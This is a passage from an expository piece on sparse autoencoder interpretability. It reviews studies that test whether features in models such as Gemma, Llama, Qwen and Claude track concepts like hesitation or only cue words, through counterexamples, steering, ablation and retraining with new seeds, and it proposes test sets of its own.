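A feature may ignore single tokens and still follow a longer verbal pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore gave up to 20 of the context-dependent features from each setting to Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. Gemini read the passages where a feature was most active, proposed a pattern and wrote texts to test it. Two kinds of text counted as counterexamples:

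- **A false positive** contains no reasoning but makes the feature fire at more than half of its maximum strength on the reasoning text.
- **A false negative** paraphrases one of the feature's strongest reasoning passages, keeps the meaning, and leaves the feature below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three successes of each kind.

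One feature of Gemma 3 4B activated on a first-person solution to an arithmetic problem about Jane, who has seven stickers and gives four away. It also activated strongly on an account by someone who had "comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans", which is a false positive. When Gemini rewrote the solution without the first person, beginning "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic", the feature barely activated, although the subtraction was the same. Gemini concluded that the feature detects "I" together with words such as "first", "next" and "effectively".

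Gemini tested 248 features from the main settings and 126 from the other settings, and classified none as a reasoning feature. The counterexamples were also fairly easy to find. For three quarters of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, finding them took at most two rounds, or ten candidates of each kind.

None of the 374 features passed, which raises the question of whether any feature could. The paper describes no trial on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as the one for Arabic script, so readers can't tell how strict the procedure is. Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdicts, and some of its texts are debatable. One text counted as containing no reasoning describes a prisoner working out how to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return, which most people would call planning. In another,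 a "paraphrase" replaces a passage of step-by-step thinking with flat statements about machine learning in healthcare, which leaves little reasoning to detect. Three failures of each kind show that a description is inexact, but they don't measure the feature's specificity or sensitivity.

Paraphrasing can also silence a feature for reasons that have little to do with what the feature represents. In TopK autoencoders, only the highest-ranked features stay active, so a slight change of wording can drop a feature below the cutoff by letting others outrank it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that paraphrasing in GPT-2 silenced 94.1% of the firings nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it. This is unlikely to explain Gemini's false negatives, since Gemini started from the passages where each feature fired most strongly. It matters more when the feature fires weakly on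 the original passages.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features, and their abstract describes the resulting changes as minimal. But one feature cut the model's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 37.9% to 13.6%, and another cut it to 20.2%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. They didn't steer with a random feature for comparison, so the drops could reflect the strength of the steering and are poor evidence for or against the features being about reasoning.

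### Why training may favor the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. They picture the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as the sum of two parts. One is a steady cue, such as "wait", which always has the same direction. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over many directions at right angles to the cue and to one another. The autoencoder pays the charge $\lambda$ for activity, as in the loss given earlier. If $x_i$ is the amount of the vector along direction $i$, the cheapest code keeps

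$$|z_i| = \max\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

Every direction loses the same fixed amount, which a large component can afford and a small one can't.

Suppose the cue and the varied part both have length 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.4, so that each direction loses 0.2. The cue keeps a length of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. If the varied part is spread over 100 directions, it has about 0.1 in each, and on average keeps about 1% of its squared length. If it is spread over four directions, it has about 0.5 in each and keeps roughly half of its squared length. The paper proves that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and gives a similar result for TopK autoencoders.

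For hesitation, the steady part would be the word "perhaps", and the varied part would be whatever the model represents about a diver on a board, a witness who changes her story or a market that stalls.

The conclusion assumes that this varied part averages out to zero, meaning that the many ways of hesitating have nothing in common except the cue. If the language model also had one direction for hesitation itself, that direction would be as steady as the one for the word "perhaps" and would survive the penalty just as well. Whether it has such a direction is the point in dispute. The argument also takes the directions as given and leaves out how an autoencoder learns them. Ma and colleagues present the argument as a motivation for their experiments, and it does show how a cue feature could arise even in a language model that represents much more than the cue.

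### How far this carries over to hesitation

Ma and colleagues selected all the features in their study by contrasting reasoning text with general web text. Written-out reasoning has a recognisable style, so ranking features by this contrast will tend to favour those that respond to the style. A feature that fired only when a solver gives up an approach would be inactive on most 64-token passages and might never reach the top 100. They limit their conclusions to features selected this way. They also do not rule out that a feature may respond to both cues and reasoning, or that the model spreads reasoning over many features.

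Reasoning is a process, so a proof is still a proof without "let me think", but hesitation is partly a matter of expression. Adding "well, I mean, perhaps" to a firm refusal makes it hesitant, and a hesitation feature should respond to that change. A large effect from added cue words would therefore count much less against a hesitation feature than against a reasoning feature. The fair test for a hesitation feature uses the cue words in a sense that expresses no hesitation, as in "wait for the beep". Removing the cue words is a good test for both kinds of feature.

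Other evidence suggests that features often survive a change of wording. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared which features of Gemma 3 27B were active at the end of 300 sentences and their paraphrases. Of the features active on either version of an English sentence, 63% on average were active on both. The study gives no matching figure for unrelated English sentences, so the comparison across languages is more informative. By the same measure, English sentences and their Russian paraphrases overlapped by 39%, against 13% for unrelated pairs. If each sentence has 15 active features, that is about eight in common instead of three or four.

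But this overlap is between whole sets of features, and the descriptions of single features were less reliable. Karne selected features that fired on both the English and Russian versions and whose descriptions were about content. These features failed to fire on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. They also failed more often when the Serbian was written in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the words were identical.

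*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) studies personality traits, which are closer to hesitation. For each of five traits, a language model paraphrased 500 pairs of texts, substantially changing the wording. The chosen feature for conscientiousness still fired on 349 of the texts with the trait and 20 of the contrasting ones. The feature for openness distinguished them less well, firing on 208 and 113. These results make it less likely that the features respond only to particular words, at least for conscientiousness. However, a paraphrase of a conscientious person's diary will probably still mention plans and deadlines in some form, and the paraphrasing did not target the particular words that activate each feature.

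### Averaging over a whole turn

If too many features respond to single words, one remedy is to train the autoencoder on input that depends less on them. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activation vectors over one whole turn of a conversation, by either the user or the assistant, and trained an autoencoder on the averages. Anthropic gives as one reason for this work that many ordinary features are "boring" ones for syntax or specific tokens.

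Averaging over the tokens in a turn should help because it shrinks the effect of a single word more than that of a sustained tone. Suppose that in a turn of 200 tokens, one "perhaps" adds 1 to its own token's vector along some direction, and a wary tone adds 0.2 to every token's vector along another. In the average, the word contributes 0.005 and the tone still contributes 0.2. Repeated cue words would fade much less, however. A single moment of hesitation in a long story would also fade, so the method is better suited to detecting a hesitant manner that lasts throughout a text.

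Der and colleagues trained ordinary and turn-averaged autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on Qwen2.5 7B. One test turn incorrectly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary features responded to digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged ones included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The test of figurative language was less informative. Both kinds of autoencoder had a feature for similes and metaphors that was active on the test sentence, but the sentence contained the word "like", so the features may have been responding to that word.

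Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a summary of each turn and two lists of feature descriptions, then chose the list that covered the turn more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time over one made from the ordinary features' strongest firings. But it was better at picking the right turn out of ten when using the ordinary features' descriptions (95.0%) than the turn-averaged ones (73.9%), because the ordinary descriptions often refer to specific words. This pattern fits a shift from words to general character. However, the judge saw only descriptions of the features, and the prompts used to generate those descriptions differed. The prompts for ordinary features marked the most active tokens, which encourages descriptions of tokens. In one variant of the judging set-up, the preference fell to chance. Der and colleagues did not add or remove cue words, so they have not directly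 shown that turn-averaged features depend less on them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that direct test on a similar design in *Beyond Token Scale*. They averaged over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5 9B and looked for features for five kinds of reasoning. The one closest to hesitation is backtracking, or revising a choice after an obstacle. They illustrate the problem with a blocked route that makes travellers turn back, which is backtracking without the word "wait", and a request to wait by the entrance, which uses the word without any backtracking.

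For each kind of reasoning, the researchers used 100 held-out passages in three versions: the original, a rewrite that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and a rewrite that kept the cue words but removed the reasoning. The feature trained on averages still detected 66% of the backtracking passages after the cue words were removed, while features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. The researchers had set each cutoff so that at most 5% of unrelated documents would exceed it, so the token-level features did no better on these passages than they would on unrelated documents.

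The comparison gives the new design an advantage, though, because the rewrites removed words that had set off the token-level features, and the cue-only versions put such words back in. No rewrites targeted the words that set off the feature trained on averages, which may depend on other vocabulary, such as words for obstacles and returning. The combined score over both kinds of rewrite is also more modest. A feature that never fired would get 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and correctly ignore every cue-only one. The token-level autoencoders scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of a design that combines two training goals scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. Averaging probably reduces the dependence on single words, but each feature still needs testing.

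### A test set for hesitation

The same design works for Amodei's first example, "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". The items below include two pairs in which both items have the same subject but only one involves hesitation.

1. She typed the message, deleted it, typed it again and put the phone face down. *(literal hesitation)*
2. She typed the message, read it through once and sent it. *(no hesitation)*
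3. Spring came to the valley for two days, withdrew and came back a week later. *(figurative hesitation)*
4. Spring came to the valley in the first week of March and stayed. *(no hesitation)*
5. I wouldn't swear to it in court, but the man looked like your brother. *(a hedged claim)*
6. The airline bought next year's fuel early in case the price of oil rose. *(a financial hedge)*
7. Wait for the beep, then press the green button. *(cue word only)*
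8. "Perhaps" has seven letters and "maybe" has five. *(cue words only)*

| The feature fires on | Description it supports |
|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | words that often accompany hesitation |
| 1 | people hesitating |
| 1 and 3 | literal or figurative hesitation |
| 5 | cautious claims |
| 1, 3, 5 and 6 | Amodei's whole phrase |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 | hesitation and hedged claims, with the cue words as a second trigger |
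| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | something else, such as short narratives |

Each item stands for a few dozen sentences on varied subjects. People who don't know how the feature responded should check the sentences, because a writer can easily slip a cue into one meant to have none. The tester should also decide beforehand how strongly the feature must fire to count, for instance by using a cutoff that few random passages exceed, as Wang and colleagues did. Testing translations of items 1, 3 and 5 would show whether the feature depends on English wording.

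### A test set for discontented music

The music example needs more care because "genres of music that express discontent," read literally, covers a punk band's cheerful love song, since the genre expresses discontent even if the song doesn't. If a feature fires on the word "punk" in a sentence about that song, it could be following the genre or just its name. Only testing it on descriptions that leave out the name can show which.

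1. Three chords and a singer shouting about his landlord: half the bands in town sounded like that after the shipyard closed. *(angry genre, not named)*
2. In the mining valleys they sang slow tunes to one guitar, verse after verse about what the company owed them. *(quiet discontented genre, not named)*
3. At weddings in the valleys they played fast tunes on two fiddles, verse after verse in praise of the bride. *(cheerful genre, not named)*
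4. The punk band's new single is a love song to a puppy. *(cheerful song in an angry genre)*
5. The grunge album for toddlers opens with a lullaby about ducks. *(cheerful song in an angry genre)*
6. The polka album for toddlers opens with a lullaby about ducks. *(cheerful genre)*
7. Country music bores me, and I wish the café would stop playing it. *(complaint about a genre)*
8. The shipyard workers marched to the town hall over six months of unpaid wages. *(discontent without music)*

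| The feature fires on | Description it supports |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | the names of certain genres |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | the names of genres in general |
| 1, 4 and 5 | loud guitar music |
| 1 and 2 | music with a discontented message |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | genres that express discontent |
| 7 | complaints about music |
| 1, 2, 7 and 8 | discontent in general |
| 1 to 7 | music |

Items 1 and 2 are the hardest to write well because "landlord", "shipyard" and "company" could activate a feature for work or poverty. The full set would therefore need other kinds of grievance, such as heartbreak, boredom or war. It would also need cheerful music in the same settings, so item 3 keeps the valleys and the repeated verses. The public feature that covers both heavy metal and hip-hop would be a good one to test first.

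## Changing a feature's strength and watching the output

A feature could fire on every hesitant sentence and still have no influence on what the model writes, so researchers need to steer with it after testing when it fires. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) borrows a definition of representation that requires both kinds of evidence. To represent a concept, part of a model must be active on instances of the concept, and manipulating that part must change the role the concept plays in the output.

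### Steering and ablation, step by step

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet as follows:

1. The model processes the text up to the middle layer, which gives an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ for each token.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The researchers keep the error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so that they can put it back later.
3. They replace the strength of feature $i$ with a value $s$ of their choice, leave all other features alone and decode again.
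4. They add the error back and let the remaining layers continue from the changed vector.

They do this at every token. Everything except feature $i$ cancels out, so if the feature's direction has length one, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(s - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting $s$ to zero removes the feature, which researchers call ablation. If the feature was inactive, steering just adds $s\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Some studies, including *AxBench*, add a fixed multiple of the direction, whatever the feature's current strength.

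In the invented example of a lawyer who hesitates over a contract, the activation vector was (2, 1), and the hesitation feature had a strength of 1.9 and the direction (1, 0). Ablating the feature gives (0.1, 1). If the feature's highest strength on ordinary text is 4, steering at five times the maximum means setting it to 20, which gives (20.1, 1). That vector is about nine times as long as the original.

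Steering often puts the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to go beyond a feature's normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they raised one feature alone, while ordinary text would activate several related features together. Most of their trials set the feature to between −10 and 10 times its maximum activation. At around 100 times, the model typically repeated one token indefinitely. Steering at ten times the maximum shows what a direction can do to the output, but ablation is better evidence of what the feature normally does because it removes only activation that was already there.

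The best-known result comes from the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When it was set to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When the transit feature was set to five times its maximum, the model answered a question about getting to the grocery store down the street with "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". Both features were described from passages where they were active and steered in conversations where they were otherwise inactive, so the match between description and output is a real test of the description. But bridges are easy to recognise in an answer, and a feature for the word "bridge" might also have produced "Walk across the bridge".

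### John wants to be alone

In one case study, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the unfinished text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. They asked which features made the model prefer "sad" to "happy" as the next word.

They ablated every active feature in turn, at each position, and measured how much the preference changed. This takes one run of the model per feature and position, so they also calculated a cheaper estimate called attribution:

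$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\ell_{\text{sad}} - \ell_{\text{happy}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit, the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ gives the direction in which a small change to the activation vector would most increase the preference for "sad". A feature gets a high attribution if it is strongly active and its direction points that way.

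Both methods ranked the same two features highest. One fires when somebody wants or needs time alone, and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other fires on sadness, crying and grief, and was active on "John feels". Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model had partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer, but that later layers were still using what he said.

Ranking the features by strength would have been less informative. Excluding features that fire on the marker at the start of a text, the feature for the wish to be alone still came first, but the next two were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Across this prompt and another about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, the correlation between a feature's strength and its ablation effect was only 0.12, compared with 0.81 for attribution. In the basketball prompt, the model had to name the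 capital of the state where Bryant played. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects on the answer, but 69 other features were more strongly active.

The sadness case is better evidence than most for a feature of mood, because John never says he is sad, so the feature can't be responding to a word for sadness. However, the words "John feels" might activate emotion features whatever he had said. One could check this by replacing his remark with a cheerful one and seeing whether the sadness feature is still active. The test also measures the output by comparing only two words, so a feature that just promoted the word "sad" would pass as easily as one that made the whole continuation sadder.

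### Coffee, coffins and regret

Ronge and colleagues ran similar trials on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. They steered the model by multiplying a feature's direction by a coefficient, so a coefficient of 10 does not mean ten times the feature's maximum.

They first reproduced the basic result with a feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. With a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

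A feature described as "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" also behaved as described on a short passage about loss. It fired most strongly on words such as "grief", "sorrow" and "regret", and more weakly on "heart" and "ache". The passage is full of sad words, so it can't show whether the feature would respond to a sad scene told in neutral ones.

When steered with a coefficient of 10, the model completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight". Without steering, it continued a sentence about summer by describing a happy family break, but with steering it described a parent who has to take the children to the beach and dislikes both sand and sea. The printed excerpts contain hardly any of the words that activate the feature. A feature that only promoted "grief" and "sorrow" would have put those words into the text, so these two continuations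 suggest that the feature affects mood. However, the summer continuation expresses reluctance more than mourning, and two short continuations are limited evidence.

In layer 29, Ronge and colleagues found a feature described as "references to coffee" that fired on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". They gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the", and it continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature with a coefficient of −20, the model wrote "casket", which also fits the burial but lacks the letters "coff". Both the firing and the steering show that the feature tracks those letters, so the description is wrong.

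Two other descriptions failed in similar ways. A feature described as "Morocco" also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Raising it changed the name of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, as expected, but also filled a description of someone's day with the word "morning". A feature described as exposure to hazards also fired on "exposure" in the photographic sense, and suppressing it removed that word from a sentence about cameras.

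The study's closest feature to hedging is one for "would have" and other hypothetical phrases. It fired most strongly on "have" after "would", and increasing its strength made the model write that a plant "would have been useless" in an explanation of photosynthesis. Ronge and colleagues count this as a success, but the result fits a feature for the phrase "would have" just as well as one for hypothetical thought.

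### Layer, strength and context

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it often had little influence. Even in the middle, the effect of a given coefficient was hard to predict:

| Feature described as | Prompt | Coefficient | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | 0 | baseball |
| | | 1 | soccer |
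| | | 2 | tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 0 | a margarita |
| | | 5 | coffee |
| | | 6 | hot tea, with coffee later |
| | | 8 | hot tea, with faulty grammar |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | 0 | hummingbird |
| | | 2, 5 and 10 | American Robin |

Some of the change in output may be due to chance, because the model samples its words partly at random. Comparing it with the effect of random directions of the same size would show how much.

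Ronge and colleagues also criticise an earlier Anthropic study of 29 features, which found that coefficients between −5 and 5 barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. They point out that a feature with no effect would leave the score unchanged too.

Context also affected when features fired. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. Another fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Five features in layer 18 had descriptions about coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each description and compared the features' responses. The matching feature responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Three features in different layers had the same description, "references to coffee", but fired and steered differently.

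Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples. They lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their study can't show how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on features for safety. The coffin sentence is also useful to someone judging a single description, because one prompt exposed an error that nothing in the description suggested.

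### Comparisons with prompting and other methods

AxBench provides the larger sample. Its researchers took 500 descriptions from public autoencoders at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models and tried to make the model bring each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

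$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/g}$$

where $c$, $r$ and $g$ are the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a steered model that mentions coffee in every line and ignores the question gets nothing.

In AxBench, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). Features did worse than both, and worse than the difference in means, a direction found by averaging the activation vectors of texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. Templeton and colleagues had found that features did better than such directions, but they built the directions from only one or two examples. In seven cases where steering with a feature worked, the directions worked equally well in two and failed in five. AxBench used 72 examples of each kind, which makes the averages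 much more reliable.

If a feature steers a model less well than a prompt does, that is little evidence about what the feature represents, because developers train these models to follow instructions. A low score could also mean that the feature's description is wrong. In this test, the "coff" feature would count as a failed attempt to steer towards coffee, although its effect on the output is exactly what its firing suggests.

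Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give some support to this explanation. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of relying on machine-written descriptions. They kept the 50 best matches for each set of features and posts, and chose a steering strength for each one separately. On several forums, these features scored about as well as AxBench's fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still did better overall, though the gap mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. The comparison is between well-matched features and ordinary ones, so it shows what the best features can do but doesn't change AxBench's finding about typical ones. The tags also name topics rather than subtler qualities such as hesitancy.

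Another reply is that researchers have been choosing the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature one score for how well it captures patterns in the input and another for how clearly it affects the output. One feature that fires on the word "primary" had a high input score of 0.82, but at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Features with high output scores and low input scores steered better and produced more fluent text. Jørgensen and Hansen also used the output score to select features, but it improved their results only modestly. For topics, at least, most of the success in steering seems to come from choosing features whose labels are well supported by evidence.

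The "primary" example suggests that strengthening a hesitation feature may not produce the expected hedging words. Raising a feature for the word "perhaps" might produce the words that tend to follow "perhaps", without any extra "perhaps". Someone who saw no hedging words could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

A weak effect could also mean that the concept is split over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by how closely their firing tracks a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions resemble that of a trained classifier tend to steer about equally well, which the paper links to this splitting.

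### What a feature responds to and what it causes

A feature's encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ determine when it fires, and its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ determines how it affects the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examine both without running any text through the model. They compare $\mathbf{e}_i$ with the vectors the model uses to read in tokens, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the vectors it uses to score possible next tokens. A feature passes if the ten tokens it matches best are similar in spelling and meaning and a few of them dominate.

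In Llama 3.1 8B, the results depend strongly on depth. On the input side, many features in the first layers pass, but almost none do after the first third of the model. On the output side, almost none pass at the start, but over half do in the last layer. So a late feature may be mainly about the next word, while its description summarises the words before it.

Liu and Deng then used ablation to test how the features affected the output. They paired each feature that passed with one that failed, from the same layer and firing at the same position. Removing the passing feature changed the logit of its best-matching token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failing features.

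This method finds features for families of words, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". A true hesitation feature could well fail this method's test, because "perhaps", "um" and "put the pen down" have no spelling in common. If a supposed hesitation feature passed, that would be a reason to suspect it was a word feature.

Even a feature that clearly matters may have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated individual features of Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded the change in all the logits each time. In all three autoencoder designs they tested, a feature's changes rarely all pointed in the same direction, as they would if it had one fixed effect. The effects of features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, often had some structure, but usually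 along several directions. Features associated with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had scattered effects, presumably because the word to copy was different each time.

Hoang and colleagues did not study tone, but in their test a hesitation feature would probably make different words more likely in different texts, such as "stopped" in a story about a diver and "arguably" in a legal opinion. Scattered effects on single words would therefore not count against it, whereas a feature that promoted "perhaps" everywhere would look more like a word feature. Since a meaningless feature could also have scattered effects, the test for hesitation has to look at whole passages.

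Strengthening a feature can also make a model discuss a concept instead of acting it out. Templeton and colleagues describe one feature as representing awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" with both "she" and "he". With the feature set to five times its maximum, the model used only "she" and "her", then explained that this was an example of a gender stereotype. Strengthening a hesitation feature might likewise make a model write confidently about indecision instead of hesitating.

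### An output measure for hesitation

If steering puts more "perhaps" into the output, the feature may represent either the word or hesitation itself. Counting hedging words can't show which. One possible test is to remove those words and check whether the output still expresses hesitation.

The tester first draws up a list of cue words, including every token that the feature's direction promotes. While the model writes, the tester sets the probability of these tokens to zero, so that it can't use them. The model then continues a few hundred varied openings, once with the feature raised and once with a random feature raised by the same amount. Raters who don't know which is which mark the continuations in which somebody or something holds back from an action or a claim. An essay about hesitation doesn't count. The measure is the difference between the two shares:

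$$E = H_{\text{feature}} - H_{\text{random}}$$

Suppose raters find hesitation in 12% of the continuations with a random feature. If the tested feature gives 13%, $E$ is one percentage point, and the feature probably increased only the use of the word "perhaps" in the unrestricted output, not hesitation in general. If it gives 48%, $E$ is 36 points, and the feature makes the model express hesitation in other ways. The comparison with a random feature is needed because disturbing the model makes it repeat itself and break off, which can look like hesitation. For the same reason, raters should discard incoherent text, and the tester should report how much they discarded.

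Ablation gives a second check by testing the feature's effect at its normal strength. The openings now have to call for hesitation, such as one about a man who has no idea whether to sign.

| Trial | Feature for "perhaps" | Feature for hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, all words allowed | often more "perhaps" | more "perhaps", and more people who stop halfway |
| Raised, cue words blocked | about the same as a random feature | much more hesitation |
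| Ablated, hesitant opening | "I'm not so sure" in place of "perhaps" | more characters who simply sign or refuse |

The last row is less decisive than the others. If several features represent the concept, removing one may change little, so only a clear drop in hesitation is informative.

Amodei's phrase also covers figurative hesitation, so some of the openings should be about markets, weather or machines.

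Even if $E$ is high, the feature might not represent hesitation. People hedge when they lack information or have bad news to give, so a feature for ignorance or bad news could also make a model hesitate. The firing tests address this, because a feature for bad news should fire on a blunt announcement of a death and a hesitation feature should not.

For the music example, the tester would block the names of genres and the usual words for anger, then have the model describe an invented band. Raters would mark whether the described music expresses discontent. Some prompts should be unrelated to music, such as one for a bus timetable. If the steered model expresses discontent there too, the feature is probably about discontent in general.

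## Checking whether the feature reappears in other autoencoders

Many different sets of features can reconstruct the activation vectors about equally well, so a hesitation feature may be an artifact of one autoencoder's training run rather than a distinction the language model relies on. If the model does rely on it, the feature should reappear when somebody retrains the autoencoder with another random seed. The published work on Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't show whether Amodei's two examples would reappear, because Templeton and colleagues describe only one autoencoder of each size.

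Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature represents a subtle concept, though. A feature for the word "perhaps" may well reappear in every run, so a feature that recurs still has to pass the tests with cue words.

### Matching features from two runs

Features come in no fixed order, so number 512 in one autoencoder may correspond to number 9,001 in another. Researchers usually pair features by direction, using cosine similarity. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run is quickest, but several features can end up with the same partner. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They applied it separately to the encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, and counted a feature as shared only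 if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees, so two features counted as shared can still differ noticeably. But 0.7 is far higher than chance would produce. The nearest of 131,072 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.07 in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

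Researchers can also match features by running both autoencoders on the same text and correlating the features' activation strengths token by token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found that, for GPT-2, this method largely agrees with comparing directions once the directions have a similarity above 0.5. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two autoencoders can have identical directions and reconstruct the vectors about equally well, yet activate different features. For example, suppose both have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and each can activate two features at a time. One could represent the vector (2, 1) as 2 × (1, 0) plus 1 × (0, 1), and the other as about 2.12 × (0.71, 0.71) plus 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71).

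Comparing when the features fire therefore matters more for hesitation. The tester could run a feature and its supposed counterpart on the hesitation test set and check that both fire on the example of the woman who keeps deleting her message, but not on "Wait for the beep".

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 features, that differed only in their random seed. They shared only about 30% of their features. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When they added seven more, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Autoencoders with more features had less overlap, and longer training increased it.

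The features that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest tended to have none, although quite a few unshared features fired more often than widely shared ones. Shared features also had better description scores on average, but a high score did not guarantee that a feature was shared. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a description score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and a description about characters embedded in longer words.

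In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature of one run reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is well above the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the dictionaries were smaller and features were matched only by their directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

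Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" occurred in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with an accuracy of 0.88. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed.

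Fragments of words dominate the unstable group, which is mildly encouraging for a hesitation feature. But the stable group includes phrases, grammatical roles and sets of related words, so a feature that responds only to the set "perhaps, maybe, might" could also be stable.

Both studies found that ReLU autoencoders, which penalize activity as in the loss given earlier, are more stable than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested JumpReLU, in which each feature learns its own threshold for firing:

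| Design | Active features per token | Variance captured | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU version is more stable but reconstructs less accurately. Some of the extra variance that TopK captures may lie in directions that it divides into features differently on each run.

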